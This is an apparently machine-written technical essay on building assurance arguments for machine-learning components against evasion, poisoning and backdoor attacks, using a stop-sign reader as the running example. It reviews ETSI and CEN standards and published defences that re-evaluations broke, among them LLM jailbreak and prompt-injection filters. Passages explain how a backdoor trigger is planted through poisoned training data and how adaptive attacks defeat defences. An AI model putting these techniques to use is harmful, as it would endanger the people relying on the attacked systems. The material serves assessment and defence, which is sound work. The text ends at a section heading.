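# Assurance Arguments for Machine Learning Components under Evasion and Poisoning Attacks

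## What an assurance argument for a learned component has to show

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power write such cases to justify putting a system into service, and regulators or independent assessors check them for gaps. A case about safety is usually called a safety case, and one about protection against attack is usually called a security case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the requirement for an explicit argument, in addition to test reports, to the 1970s, and the practice of dividing the argument into separate claims with their own evidence to the 1990s.

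Many systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing by hand. A typical example is the software that recognises road signs in a car's camera image. An attacker can target such a component through its data by crafting an image that it misreads, tampering with the examples it learns from, or planting a behaviour that appears only on a chosen signal. An argument that the component is adequately protected against these attacks builds on the ordinary argument that it is reliable, so the reliability argument comes first.

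### A camera that looks for stop signs

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work through the example of a component that reports whether a camera image contains a stop sign. The car has to stop at junctions that have one, so the dangerous error is to miss a sign without signalling any uncertainty. Their top claim is that the probability of such a miss is below 0.002, which they aim to show with a confidence of 0.9999. Both figures are illustrative.

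Several sub-claims support the top claim. One is that the component misses few enough signs in testing. As evidence, it must miss fewer than 149 stop signs in a test on 100,000 images of them. A true miss rate of 0.002 would produce about 200 misses, and the lower limit allows for chance. Another sub-claim is that the test images are a representative sample with correct labels. A third is that cars use the component only where its makers meant it to work, which in the example is public streets in Germany. This setting is the context of the case, and the top claim has no support outside it.

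A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, where the defeater is possible unexpected wind shear higher up. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish defeaters that undercut, because the evidence is too thin or not relevant to the claim, from defeaters that rebut, because other evidence contradicts the claim. If all 100,000 stop-sign pictures date from summer, that undercuts the test result, whereas a log of a car driving past signs it failed to detect would rebut the claim.

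Kläs and colleagues deal with one defeater numerically. A car will sometimes cross into France, and Germany may redesign its signs. They estimate the share *o* of uses that fall outside the intended scope, assume that the component always fails there, and bound the overall probability *p* of a dangerous miss by

*p* ≤ *q*(1 − *o*) + *o*,

where *q* is the probability of a miss inside the scope. With *o* at 0.0005, the test has to show a *q* below about 0.0015 and no longer just below 0.002. A stricter test has thus absorbed the doubt. There are other ways to treat a defeater, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets them out: the authors of a case can show that the doubt is mistaken, mitigate it, or leave it standing as a residual risk that someone has to accept before deployment.

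Two notations are common for writing such cases. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents a case as a diagram. Strategies connect goals (the claims) to the sub-goals that support them, and the lowest goals rest on solutions (references to evidence), with context and assumptions attached at the side. The other notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about some object, an argument as a rule that leads to the claim from what is known or assumed, and evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts. Neither notation makes an argument sound, and the reference document for GSN, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), warns that drawing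 an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

### The attacks and the threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers predictive systems, such as the sign reader, separately from generative ones. It divides attacks on predictive systems into those made during training and those made once the model is in use.

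In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes the component give a wrong output while it is in use, often by slightly changing an ordinary input. The altered input is called an adversarial example. One example would be a stop sign with a few stickers that cause camera software to read it as a speed limit sign.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters examples during training, or tampers with the model's parameters directly. Direct tampering is mostly a danger where many parties send updates to a shared model or where a supplier delivers the model ready-made. Poisoning may degrade the model in general or target a few chosen inputs.

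A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. To plant one by poisoning, an attacker might add training pictures of stop signs that carry a small yellow square and are labelled as speed limits, then later stick a yellow square on a real stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Backdoors are a problem for the assurance case because the 100,000 test images contain no yellow squares, so a poisoned component can pass that test as easily as an untouched one.

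The threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and it determines which of these attacks matter.

- Goal. The NIST taxonomy distinguishes breaking availability (the system stops giving timely service), violating integrity (it gives the outputs the attacker wants) and compromising privacy (it leaks its training data or its design). Evasion and backdoors are integrity attacks; poisoning can serve either of the first two goals.
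- Knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and any defence. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works. Gray-box covers the range between, for example an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.
- Access. The attacker may be able to send queries to the model and read its answers, or reach the source code, the model file or the data pipeline.
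- Permitted changes. This part sets limits, such as how far each pixel may move, how much of a sign stickers may cover, what fraction of the training set the attacker controls, and whether the attacker may alter labels as well as images.

A threat model for the stop-sign reader might describe an attacker who wants cars to drive through one particular junction without stopping. The attacker owns a car of the same make and can test unlimited images on it, but has never seen the network's parameters. They can put stickers on the sign but cannot alter the training data. If the manufacturer buys labelled pictures from an outside contractor, the attacker may be able to alter that data after all, so the threat model has to include poisoning. White-box attackers may be rare in practice, but evaluators assume them anyway to find out how the system performs against the worst adversary.

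### An opponent in place of chance, and no specification

The stop-sign test works because its images represent those that cars will meet. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general method, in which random tests that follow the operational profile (the probability distribution of inputs expected in normal use) can justify a claim about the probability of failure. An attacker does not draw inputs from that distribution. A component may misread only one ordinary image in a thousand, even though nearly every image it reads correctly has a slightly altered version that it would misread. The random test measures only how often the component misreads ordinary images.

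The method Kläs and colleagues apply to trips to France is harder to apply to attacks, because *o* is harder to estimate. Here *o* would be the share of stop-sign encounters in which someone has doctored the sign. If every attack succeeds, one doctored encounter in 500 uses up the whole allowance of 0.002. Past fleet data can show how often cars leave Germany, and drivers don't start crossing the border because the safety case assumed they rarely would. An attacker, however, can target stop signs because the safety case assumed that few would be doctored, and once a working sticker pattern circulates, the old estimate no longer holds.

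Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, agree with the view that checking extreme cases is neither necessary nor realistic, since every application accepts some risk and a failure probability below a threshold is good enough. This seems right for rain, dirt and faded paint. But estimating the failure probability under attack requires a probability distribution over attacks, and the opponent picks the attack after studying the system. Bloomfield and Rushby note an asymmetry familiar from computer security, that the attacker has to find only one vulnerability while the defender has to guard against all of them.

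The other difference is in how engineers judge correctness. They check ordinary software against a specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that the main safety standard for road-vehicle electronics assumes a complete specification of each component, and asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Nobody can write one in full, which is one reason for using machine learning. A training set takes its place, but it is necessarily incomplete. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas training makes a model correct at most on the examples it has seen, and even there only within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. The problem comes more from perception than from learning itself. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly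 automated vehicles* (2021), engineers can usually state in precise mathematics what a learned controller should do, but not what a learned camera component should do.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) acknowledges that part of the appeal of machine learning is leaving requirements implicit in the data, but says this is difficult for rare events such as accidents, for which developers must still specify concrete requirements. Attacks add to the difficulty in two ways. First, deciding whether a model has mislabelled a crafted image takes a human judgement each time. Researchers avoid this with a partial specification: all images within a small distance of a correctly labelled image should receive the same label. A model can be tested against this rule and sometimes proved to satisfy it, but the rule may not cover a stop sign with a large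 sticker on it, which any driver would still recognise. Second, where the data serves as the specification, poisoning the data changes the specification, so a model that has learned the yellow square is behaving consistently with its training examples.

### A skeleton with four branches

An argument about attacks therefore needs more than a new test under the old top claim. Its top claim might be that the sign reader is adequately protected against evasion and poisoning, in this car, on these roads. Four sub-claims support it:

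1. The threat model is adequate. It covers the attackers that the system can be expected to meet.
2. Evasion is under control. Within the threat model, crafted inputs do not cause dangerous misreadings more often than the system can bear.
3. Training data and model origin are under control. Nobody within the threat model has been able to corrupt what the component learned, or to swap or alter the model on its way into the car.
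4. The remaining risk is tolerable at system level, given everything else in the car.

Earlier work supplies parts of this argument. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) outlines an assurance case for an experimental vehicle that runs from its social setting down to the learned model, in both benign and adversarial environments. *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (2024) adds attacks to a GSN diagram as counterclaims. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) notes that the road-vehicle security standard ISO 21434 already requires some argument of this kind.

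The division into four can itself fail. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that splitting a claim is deductive only when accompanied by a further claim that the list of parts is complete. Here the list is complete only under assumptions. For example, an intruder who breaks into the car's internal network and overwrites the sign reader's output has attacked neither its inputs nor its training, so the case has to explicitly assign that threat to conventional security engineering.

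The threat-model branch has the same problem, because it relies on a list of attackers that may be incomplete. Engineers can support the list with incident records, the research literature and expert review, but none of these rules out an unlisted attacker. A team may also have chosen a threat model because it was easy to test, such as small pixel changes, when real attackers can use stickers and paint. The list also goes out of date as new attacks appear. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 references on attacks and defences between 2021 and July 2024.

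The typical evidence for the evasion branch is that the evaluators attacked the component and failed. How much this is worth depends on how likely they were to fail against a weak component too. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence *e* for a claim *c* by a measure such as that of Kemeny and Oppenheim,

[P(*e*|*c*) − P(*e*|not *c*)] / [P(*e*|*c*) + P(*e*|not *c*)],

which is near zero when the evidence would turn up either way. They mostly advise against putting in actual numbers, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose a robust component always survives the evaluators' attack. If a fragile one survives it nine times in ten, the measure comes to about 0.05; if a fragile one survives only one time in ten, to about 0.82. The test report reads the same in both cases. So the inference from "our attacks failed" to "attacks fail" rests on the strength of the attacks, and published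 defences have a poor record on that point. A mathematical proof would avoid the problem for the set of inputs it covers, but Vassilev and colleagues describe many of the advances in mitigation as empirical and limited, adopted because they appear to work.

For data and origin, the evidence consists of records of where the data came from and checks on its content. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists systematic checks of chosen attributes, sampling and cross-checks. These are sensible tools against sloppy data, but sampling is weak against a deliberate poisoner. If one image in 10,000 is bad and an inspector looks at 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing no bad image is about 90 per cent. An inspector who does see one may not recognise it, since in clean-label poisoning every label is right and the harmful content is in the image itself. Provenance records can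 show which supplier delivered a file without showing what the supplier did to it. The evidence can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues observe that the owner of an AI system often depends on a model that a third party maintains and may update without notice, so evidence about last month's model may not apply to this month's.

The system-level branch has to connect component figures to accidents, and the ordinary safety literature already has a gap here. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) find that an earlier template doesn't connect two of its sample claims, that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images containing them. Their own method counts only misperceptions that can lead to a crash. Failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous while the same failure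 at a distance is harmless, and the hazard often depends on a sequence of errors over several frames. Counting this way helps the defender, because many successful attacks on a component will do no harm to the car. But the argument can fail if it relies on other frames to make up for a miss. A car approaching a junction sees the stop sign in many frames, so a detection in one could make up for a miss in another if misses were random. A doctored sign may be missed in every frame, and by every car that runs the same model. The component claim in Salay and colleagues' method also assumes that all other parts of the vehicle work as designed, and an attacker who can reach a second sensor may make that assumption false.

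Confidence in the top claim can be lower than confidence in any of the four branches that support it. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidences when the claims are independent and the steps deductive, so four branches at 95 per cent each give about 81 per cent for the top claim. These branches are not independent, however, because the evasion and data branches both make their claims "within the threat model" and the system-level branch deals with the risk they leave. If the threat model wrongly omits stickers, the evasion tests covered the wrong attacks and the system-level risk figure is too low.

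## European and international security standards as templates for the argument

A manufacturer who must fill in the four branches will probably look first for a standard that already lists what to show. Two recent European documents offer such a list. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a finished standard from the European telecommunications standards body and applies to any AI system meant for deployment. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, better known as prEN 18282, is a May 2026 draft from two other European standards bodies, written to support one paragraph of the EU's AI Act, Article 15(5).

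To use either document as a template, one treats each provision as a claim and identifies the evidence that would support it. Process evidence shows that people carried out a task, such as drawing up a threat model, logging their data sources or running a test. Resistance evidence shows that the component withstands attacks of a stated kind and strength. The two can carry different weight under the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of the makers of robust components can produce a signed record of a security test, and that 80 per cent of the makers of fragile ones can too. The existence of the record then scores (0.95 − 0.80)/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.09. The test results in the record may score much higher if the attacks were strong.

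### Article 15(5) and its dates

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, for example in recruitment, education or medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ...". Technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

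The Act does not specify how resilient a system must be. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the word "appropriate" as an acknowledgement that complex models cannot resist every attack, because nobody can foresee all attacks and attackers adapt to each defence. The required level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. They also point out that Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors and faults, whereas Article 15(5) requires only that they be "resilient" against attacks. They infer a slightly lower standard for attacks, over which the provider has less control. If they are right, the law requires less resilience against attacks than against accidents, even though ordinary reliability testing helps least against attacks.

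These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU product-safety law, partly because standards were late, according to its recitals. The Commission had proposed to start the transition period only after confirming that standards were available, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duties will therefore begin on those dates even if no standard is ready.

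Most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to cars. The maker of the stop-sign reader can still follow the draft, since CEN and CENELEC allow for its use outside the high-risk class.

The Act's grace period for products it covers is poorly suited to attacks. If one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider may keep selling further units without new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. This makes sense for hazards that stay the same, but an image classifier in a medical device can become easier to attack each year as new methods circulate, even if its design does not change.

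The draft standard is also more than eight months late. It went out on 7 May 2026 for public enquiry, when national standards bodies and others comment. The German enquiry ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN. A mid-2026 catalogue entry still lists the draft at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that drafts written for the AI Act can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry will be held for the next version. The first edition can therefore appear without an answer to a sound defeater, even if a reviewer raised it during the enquiry.

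A published standard takes effect under the Act only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has it cited. A provider who follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This lets the provider infer "we meet Article 15(5)" from "we followed the standard". An assurance case must go further and argue from legal compliance to "the component is adequately protected", and the presumption does not support that step.

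### Four provisions of EN 304 223 as claims

ETSI groups its provisions under thirteen principles covering design through disposal. In these provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and the difference matters when a manufacturer claims to conform.

Provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to a claim about resistance. It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI's definitions count data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, so the provision applies to both the data branch and the evasion branch. For the sign reader, a manufacturer could offer design documents showing that engineers added doctored signs to the training set. This process evidence might satisfy an assessor who emphasises "designed", but one who emphasises "withstand" would want test results. These might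 show, for example, that the car missed no more than a stated share of doctored signs after testers who knew the network and its defences had a month to find sticker patterns. The provision does not specify the attacker, the effort or the share, so two competent assessors could look at the same file and disagree about whether the car conforms.

Provision 5.2.4-2 concerns training data from public sources. ETSI concedes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It therefore requires them to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The recommended minimum is the source, such as a web address, with the date and time of collection. A log satisfies the provision and helps the developer respond to later reports of poisoning. For example, if researchers report that a photo site served doctored stop signs from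 3 to 10 March, a developer whose log shows a download on 5 March knows that the model needs attention, while one who downloaded in February can rule out that attack. The log does not support the claim that the training data is clean. Unless the developer also kept the files, it doesn't show which pictures the site delivered on 5 March.

ETSI covers the origin of the model better. It requires developers who pass model components to others to release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. If the car maker obtains the hash by a route that the attacker does not control and checks the network against it, the car maker will detect a swapped or altered network. This check provides evidence against tampering in transit, but not against a backdoor that was in the network before the developer computed the hash.

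Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to ensure that every model, application or system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. A dated test report satisfies this even if every attack succeeded, because the provision doesn't specify a result. Only provision 5.1.2-2 would then prevent release. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the testers be independent. Compliance checklists can have the same weakness. For example, *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes/no check on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". To use the testing as evidence of resistance, the manufacturer has to include the report's content in the assurance case: the attacks tried, what the testers knew, how often the attacks succeeded, and why a fragile component would have failed the tests.

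Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat security testing. The evidence would be a release history and a test history showing a test for every major release. This would show that developers followed a process, but whether it also shows resistance to attack depends, as before, on the tests. Because a manufacturer can skip the retest and still conform, an argument may face the common defeater that its evidence belongs to an earlier model. ETSI is stricter elsewhere about a smaller change, stating that developers and operators *shall* carry out threat modelling when they add or update a configuration option. ETSI also does not define "major". A phone keyboard that keeps learning from its users may change a great deal over a year without any update that anyone would call major.

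Several of ETSI's provisions on risk management help with the system-level branch. Developers must tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users. ETSI also states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, which in an assurance case is residual risk. Operators choose their controls based partly on cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". This may be reasonable for a chatbot that drafts e-mails, but the company's tolerance is the wrong standard for a sign reader at a road junction, because the people in the crossing car bear the risk and never agreed to it. The sign reader's case would need a limit set outside the company, such as a tolerable accident rate.

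### The draft prEN 18282

The draft is structured more like an assurance argument. Its clauses run from the circumstances of use through vulnerabilities, threats and risks to measures, tests and documentation. The headings fit the four branches fairly well. The clauses on circumstances, vulnerabilities and threats would inform the threat model, and it is clear where those on evasion and poisoning would go. A clause on risk acceptance belongs at system level. National standards bodies such as DIN sell the full text. The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and part of the definitions, so only the headings of the clauses on measures and tests are free to read.

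The draft organises its measures around the sequence in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Its headings repeat these five steps for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The sample defines detecting as identifying an attack or attempted attack during training, deployment or operation, and controlling as limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. The draft defines the other three steps later, outside the sample, but the ordinary meanings of the words are a fair guide. For the sign reader, the maker might prevent some attacks by training on doctored signs, and detect others by comparing the camera's reading with a map that shows a stop sign at the junction. The car could respond by slowing down. The maker could resolve the problem by retraining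 the network, and control the damage in the meantime by having all cars rely on the map at that junction.

In an argument, each step becomes a claim with its own evidence, and most of the later claims depend on detection. If the car doesn't detect the attack, it will not slow down, and its maker will not retrain the model. Multiplying the failure rates of successive measures shows only how well they work together against a fixed collection of attacks. To use invented figures, if training defeats 90 per cent of those attacks and the comparison with the map catches 90 per cent of the rest, only 1 per cent get through. But an attacker who knows about the map can pick a junction where it is out of date and concentrate on the camera, and the comparison then contributes nothing. The evidence for a sequence of measures therefore has to include attacks on the whole sequence, which may belong under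 the draft's clause on "composite and red-team testing".

Some of the draft's definitions affect the threat model. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one, which arguably excludes a stop sign with two large stickers on it. The sign does fall under the draft's broader term, model evasion, which covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A manufacturer who planned tests from the narrower definition could leave out stickers.

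Two headings in the testing clause concern matters that EN 304 223 leaves open. The first is "Attacker knowledge assumptions" (11.5.4). The same network may withstand black-box attacks and fail against white-box ones, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which kind the testers used. The heading shows that the draft addresses this, but only the full text can show whether it requires white-box tests. The second is "Acceptance criteria" (11.9). According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. Such a criterion might be a figure or a rule that the provider must set a figure before testing. These would support very different arguments, since under the rule the provider chooses how hard the test is to pass.

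Two of the principles that the introduction gives for reading the document also limit what conformity can show. Under Principle 3, techniques are not equally mature for all systems, so where one is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Suppose a method for proving robustness cannot handle full-size camera images, and the maker of the sign reader installs a detector for unusual images instead. The method's limitation explains why the maker didn't use it, but is not evidence that the detector works. An assessor should look for separate evidence of that in the justification.

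Principle 4 disclaims any guarantee of protection against all possible attacks, which no standard could give. The draft describes measures for "appropriate cybersecurity resilience". A top claim of the form "the component conforms to prEN 18282, so it is adequately protected" therefore goes further than CEN and CENELEC do.

### Whether any document sets a number

EN 304 223 sets no numerical threshold for resistance to attack, such as a maximum success rate for attackers, a minimum accuracy on altered inputs or a limit on the share of poisoned training data. Only buyers of the draft of prEN 18282 can read the clauses that would show whether it sets one.

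Most of the related documents serve other purposes. The NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, names attacks and mitigations but does not set requirements. Its classes of attacker goals, knowledge and access are a good checklist for the threat-model branch. ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, was published on 14 October 2026. According to its scope, it aims to inform organisations about the consequences of AI-specific threats and ways to detect and mitigate them, so it probably offers advice without setting pass criteria.

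The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on assessing the robustness of neural networks, comes closer to covering evidence of resistance to attack. Part 2 covers formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays the same for all inputs within a chosen distance of a given input. Someone still has to decide how large that distance must be for a particular application, such as recognizing stop signs.

Two ETSI documents accompany EN 304 223. TR 104 066 is a technical report on security testing of AI, so it informs readers but sets no requirements. TS 104 216 gives guidance on assessing systems against EN 304 223. The standard has no threshold for resistance, so an assessor who wants one must take it from another source.

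There are good reasons for a general standard not to set a number. The usual measure would be robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still handles correctly under a specified attack. A requirement of 90 per cent is meaningless unless the attack is specified, and the right attack for testing a sign reader is useless for testing a system that sorts job applications. Even with the attack fixed, the choice of metric can mislead. Nolte and colleagues describe a common practice of comparing accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs and treating a smaller gap as better robustness. If one model reads 99 per cent of ordinary signs and 60 per cent of attacked ones, and another reads 70 and 55 per cent, the second has a gap of 15 points rather than 39 but is worse on both kinds of sign.

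The assurance case for a particular product should still include a figure for accuracy under attack. Article 15(3) of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use, but it does not cover accuracy under attack. The instructions given to a hospital could therefore state that a classifier is right on 97 per cent of scans without giving a figure for scans that someone has tampered with.

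### An assurance case for language models

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) try to link the Act's requirements to an assurance case. They sketch two cases in Goal Structuring Notation for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Attackers typically word a request to such a model so that it produces something its developers meant to prevent.

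They place safeguards in five layers. The first is the interface, where access controls or warnings may deter an attacker. The next three are filters on the input, the model itself, and filters on the output. The fifth is help for the people or programs that use the output, such as an isolated environment for trying out generated code. A sixth layer, above these, is for reasoning and reporting. It includes the assurance case, and in it developers track incidents and revise the safeguards.

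The first case concerns models that translate or write computer code. Its top goal is that the system is robust to adversarial attacks, and the argument divides this goal by programming language. The evidence includes tests that translated code still does the same thing, and tools that check for known weaknesses such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The second case concerns ordinary language and divides the goal by type of attack. Against hand-written attacks, it relies on recognising common patterns. Against automatically generated attacks, it uses one filter that rejects text to which the model assigns low probability and another that rephrases suspicious requests. Both diagrams include counter-claims, such as the claim that an attacker may switch context in ways the safeguards do not cover.

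The code case has better evidence because a developer can run a translated program and compare its output with the original's. There is no similar test for whether a paragraph is harmful. In the second case, much of the support is that a filter exists, which is process evidence until someone measures how often attackers get past it. Both cases are illustrations, and neither includes such measurements.

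The top goal is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues hold that successful attacks will occur, and that the strength of the case depends on how well the system deals with them. Taken literally, a goal of being "robust to adversarial attacks" would then be false once one attack succeeded. It would fit their view better to claim that attacks succeed at no more than a stated rate and that the developers contain the harm within a stated time. Incident records could support or rebut that claim. They also limit their work to models that receive no further training, because further training would require new evidence about the safeguards.

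### A workable baseline, or compliance without resistance

One argument for these standards is that many developers currently do little about security. Nolte and colleagues quote the Commission's own impact assessment of the Act, which expected serious companies to make accurate and robust products anyway and wanted legal requirements so that "substandard operators" would have to improve their procedures. A developer with no record of its data sources, no incident plan and no security tests would become considerably safer by conforming to EN 304 223. Some provisions also hinder attacks directly. ETSI requires controls against attacks through a model's online interface and gives rate limits as an example. If an attack takes 100,000 queries and the limit is 1,000 a day, the attacker needs 100 days and may attract attention. The limit doesn't help against someone who owns a car and can show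 its camera as many signs as they like. A general standard that named particular attacks and pass marks would soon be out of date.

The opposing worry is that a provider can comply in full and still deploy a component that any competent attacker could defeat. Nolte and colleagues do not go that far, but their analysis partly supports this worry. They find the required level of protection unclear. They also observe that the law regulates whole systems while most research tests models on their own. They conclude that providers have to assess each component and then combine the results, which they acknowledge is difficult because components can depend on one another. The wording of EN 304 223 adds some support, since three of the four provisions above can be met with records alone and the fourth, on withstanding attacks, does not specify an attacker.

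The worry seems justified for the evasion branch but exaggerated for the rest. Records and hashes are much of the evidence anyone can offer on the origin of data and models, and an incident plan is useful even if every safeguard fails. For evasion, a manufacturer who starts from EN 304 223 has to add its own threat model, the effort allowed to the testers and the attack success rate the car can tolerate to provision 5.1.2-2. The manufacturer should write these down before testing starts, because almost any result can pass if the rate is set afterwards.

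## Published defences that were broken and what test evidence is worth

To show that attacks on its sign reader rarely succeed, a manufacturer needs testers who would find the attacks that work. Published research gives reason to doubt that testers usually find them. Hundreds of papers propose defences against adversarial examples, and most report that attacks on the defence largely failed. Between 2017 and 2025, four teams each attacked a batch of these defences again, and most of the defences proved weaker than first reported.

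### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Most of the image research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change every pixel, but by no more than a limit ε, usually about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes this small leave the picture looking the same to a person, but a good attack at this limit makes an undefended model misclassify almost every image.

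Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten detectors from seven papers. A detector flags doctored images rather than trying to classify them correctly. Against simple attacks like those in the original papers, several detectors caught between 96 and nearly 100 per cent of doctored images. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger attack that took no account of the detector. One detector's detection rate fell from 99 to 81 per cent, and it also flagged 28 per cent of untouched images. None of the ten withstood an attacker who knew how the detector worked. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Keeping the parameters secret helped little, because adversarial examples made against one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. For one detector, examples made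 on a similar model with separate training data worked 98 per cent of the time.

The next re-evaluation, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attackers and did not rest on a proof. Its attacks broke six completely and one partly. Four of these seven had 0 per cent accuracy under attack, and the other three had 5, 9 and 55 per cent. The remaining two defences both used adversarial training, and their claims held, with accuracies of 47 and 15 per cent under attack.

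By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen such papers and got past every defence. The table gives some figures from the last two studies. The attackers' limits differ between rows, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

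| Defence | Re-evaluation | Accuracy under attack, as reported | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
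| Ensemble diversity | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 43.9% |

The correction in the last row is larger than it looks, because the same model reaches 42.5 per cent without the defence. Mixup inference therefore adds about one percentage point, compared with about fifteen in its original evaluation.

### Twelve defences for language models

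Attacks on language models come in two main kinds. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help its developers wanted it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an e-mail, and the model acts on them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that such problems are less clearly defined than those involving images. For instance, no equivalent of ε limits which texts an attacker may write.

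*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; also at USENIX Security 2026) tested twelve defences. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. For two defences that mark or repeat the user's instructions so that the model keeps to them, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1 per cent on a standard set of attacks to over 95 per cent. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, it rose from 2 to 96 per cent. A filter called PIGuard did best, with an attack success rate of 71 per cent. For MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, the rate was 76 per cent when the attack search had no information about the defence and 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked.

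These rates are for determined attackers. Each attack is a search involving many attempts and feedback, so a 95 per cent success rate does not mean that 95 in 100 malicious e-mails get through. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. An assurance case could make the same claim if its threat model includes only such attackers and justifies excluding others.

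### Why the original tests misled

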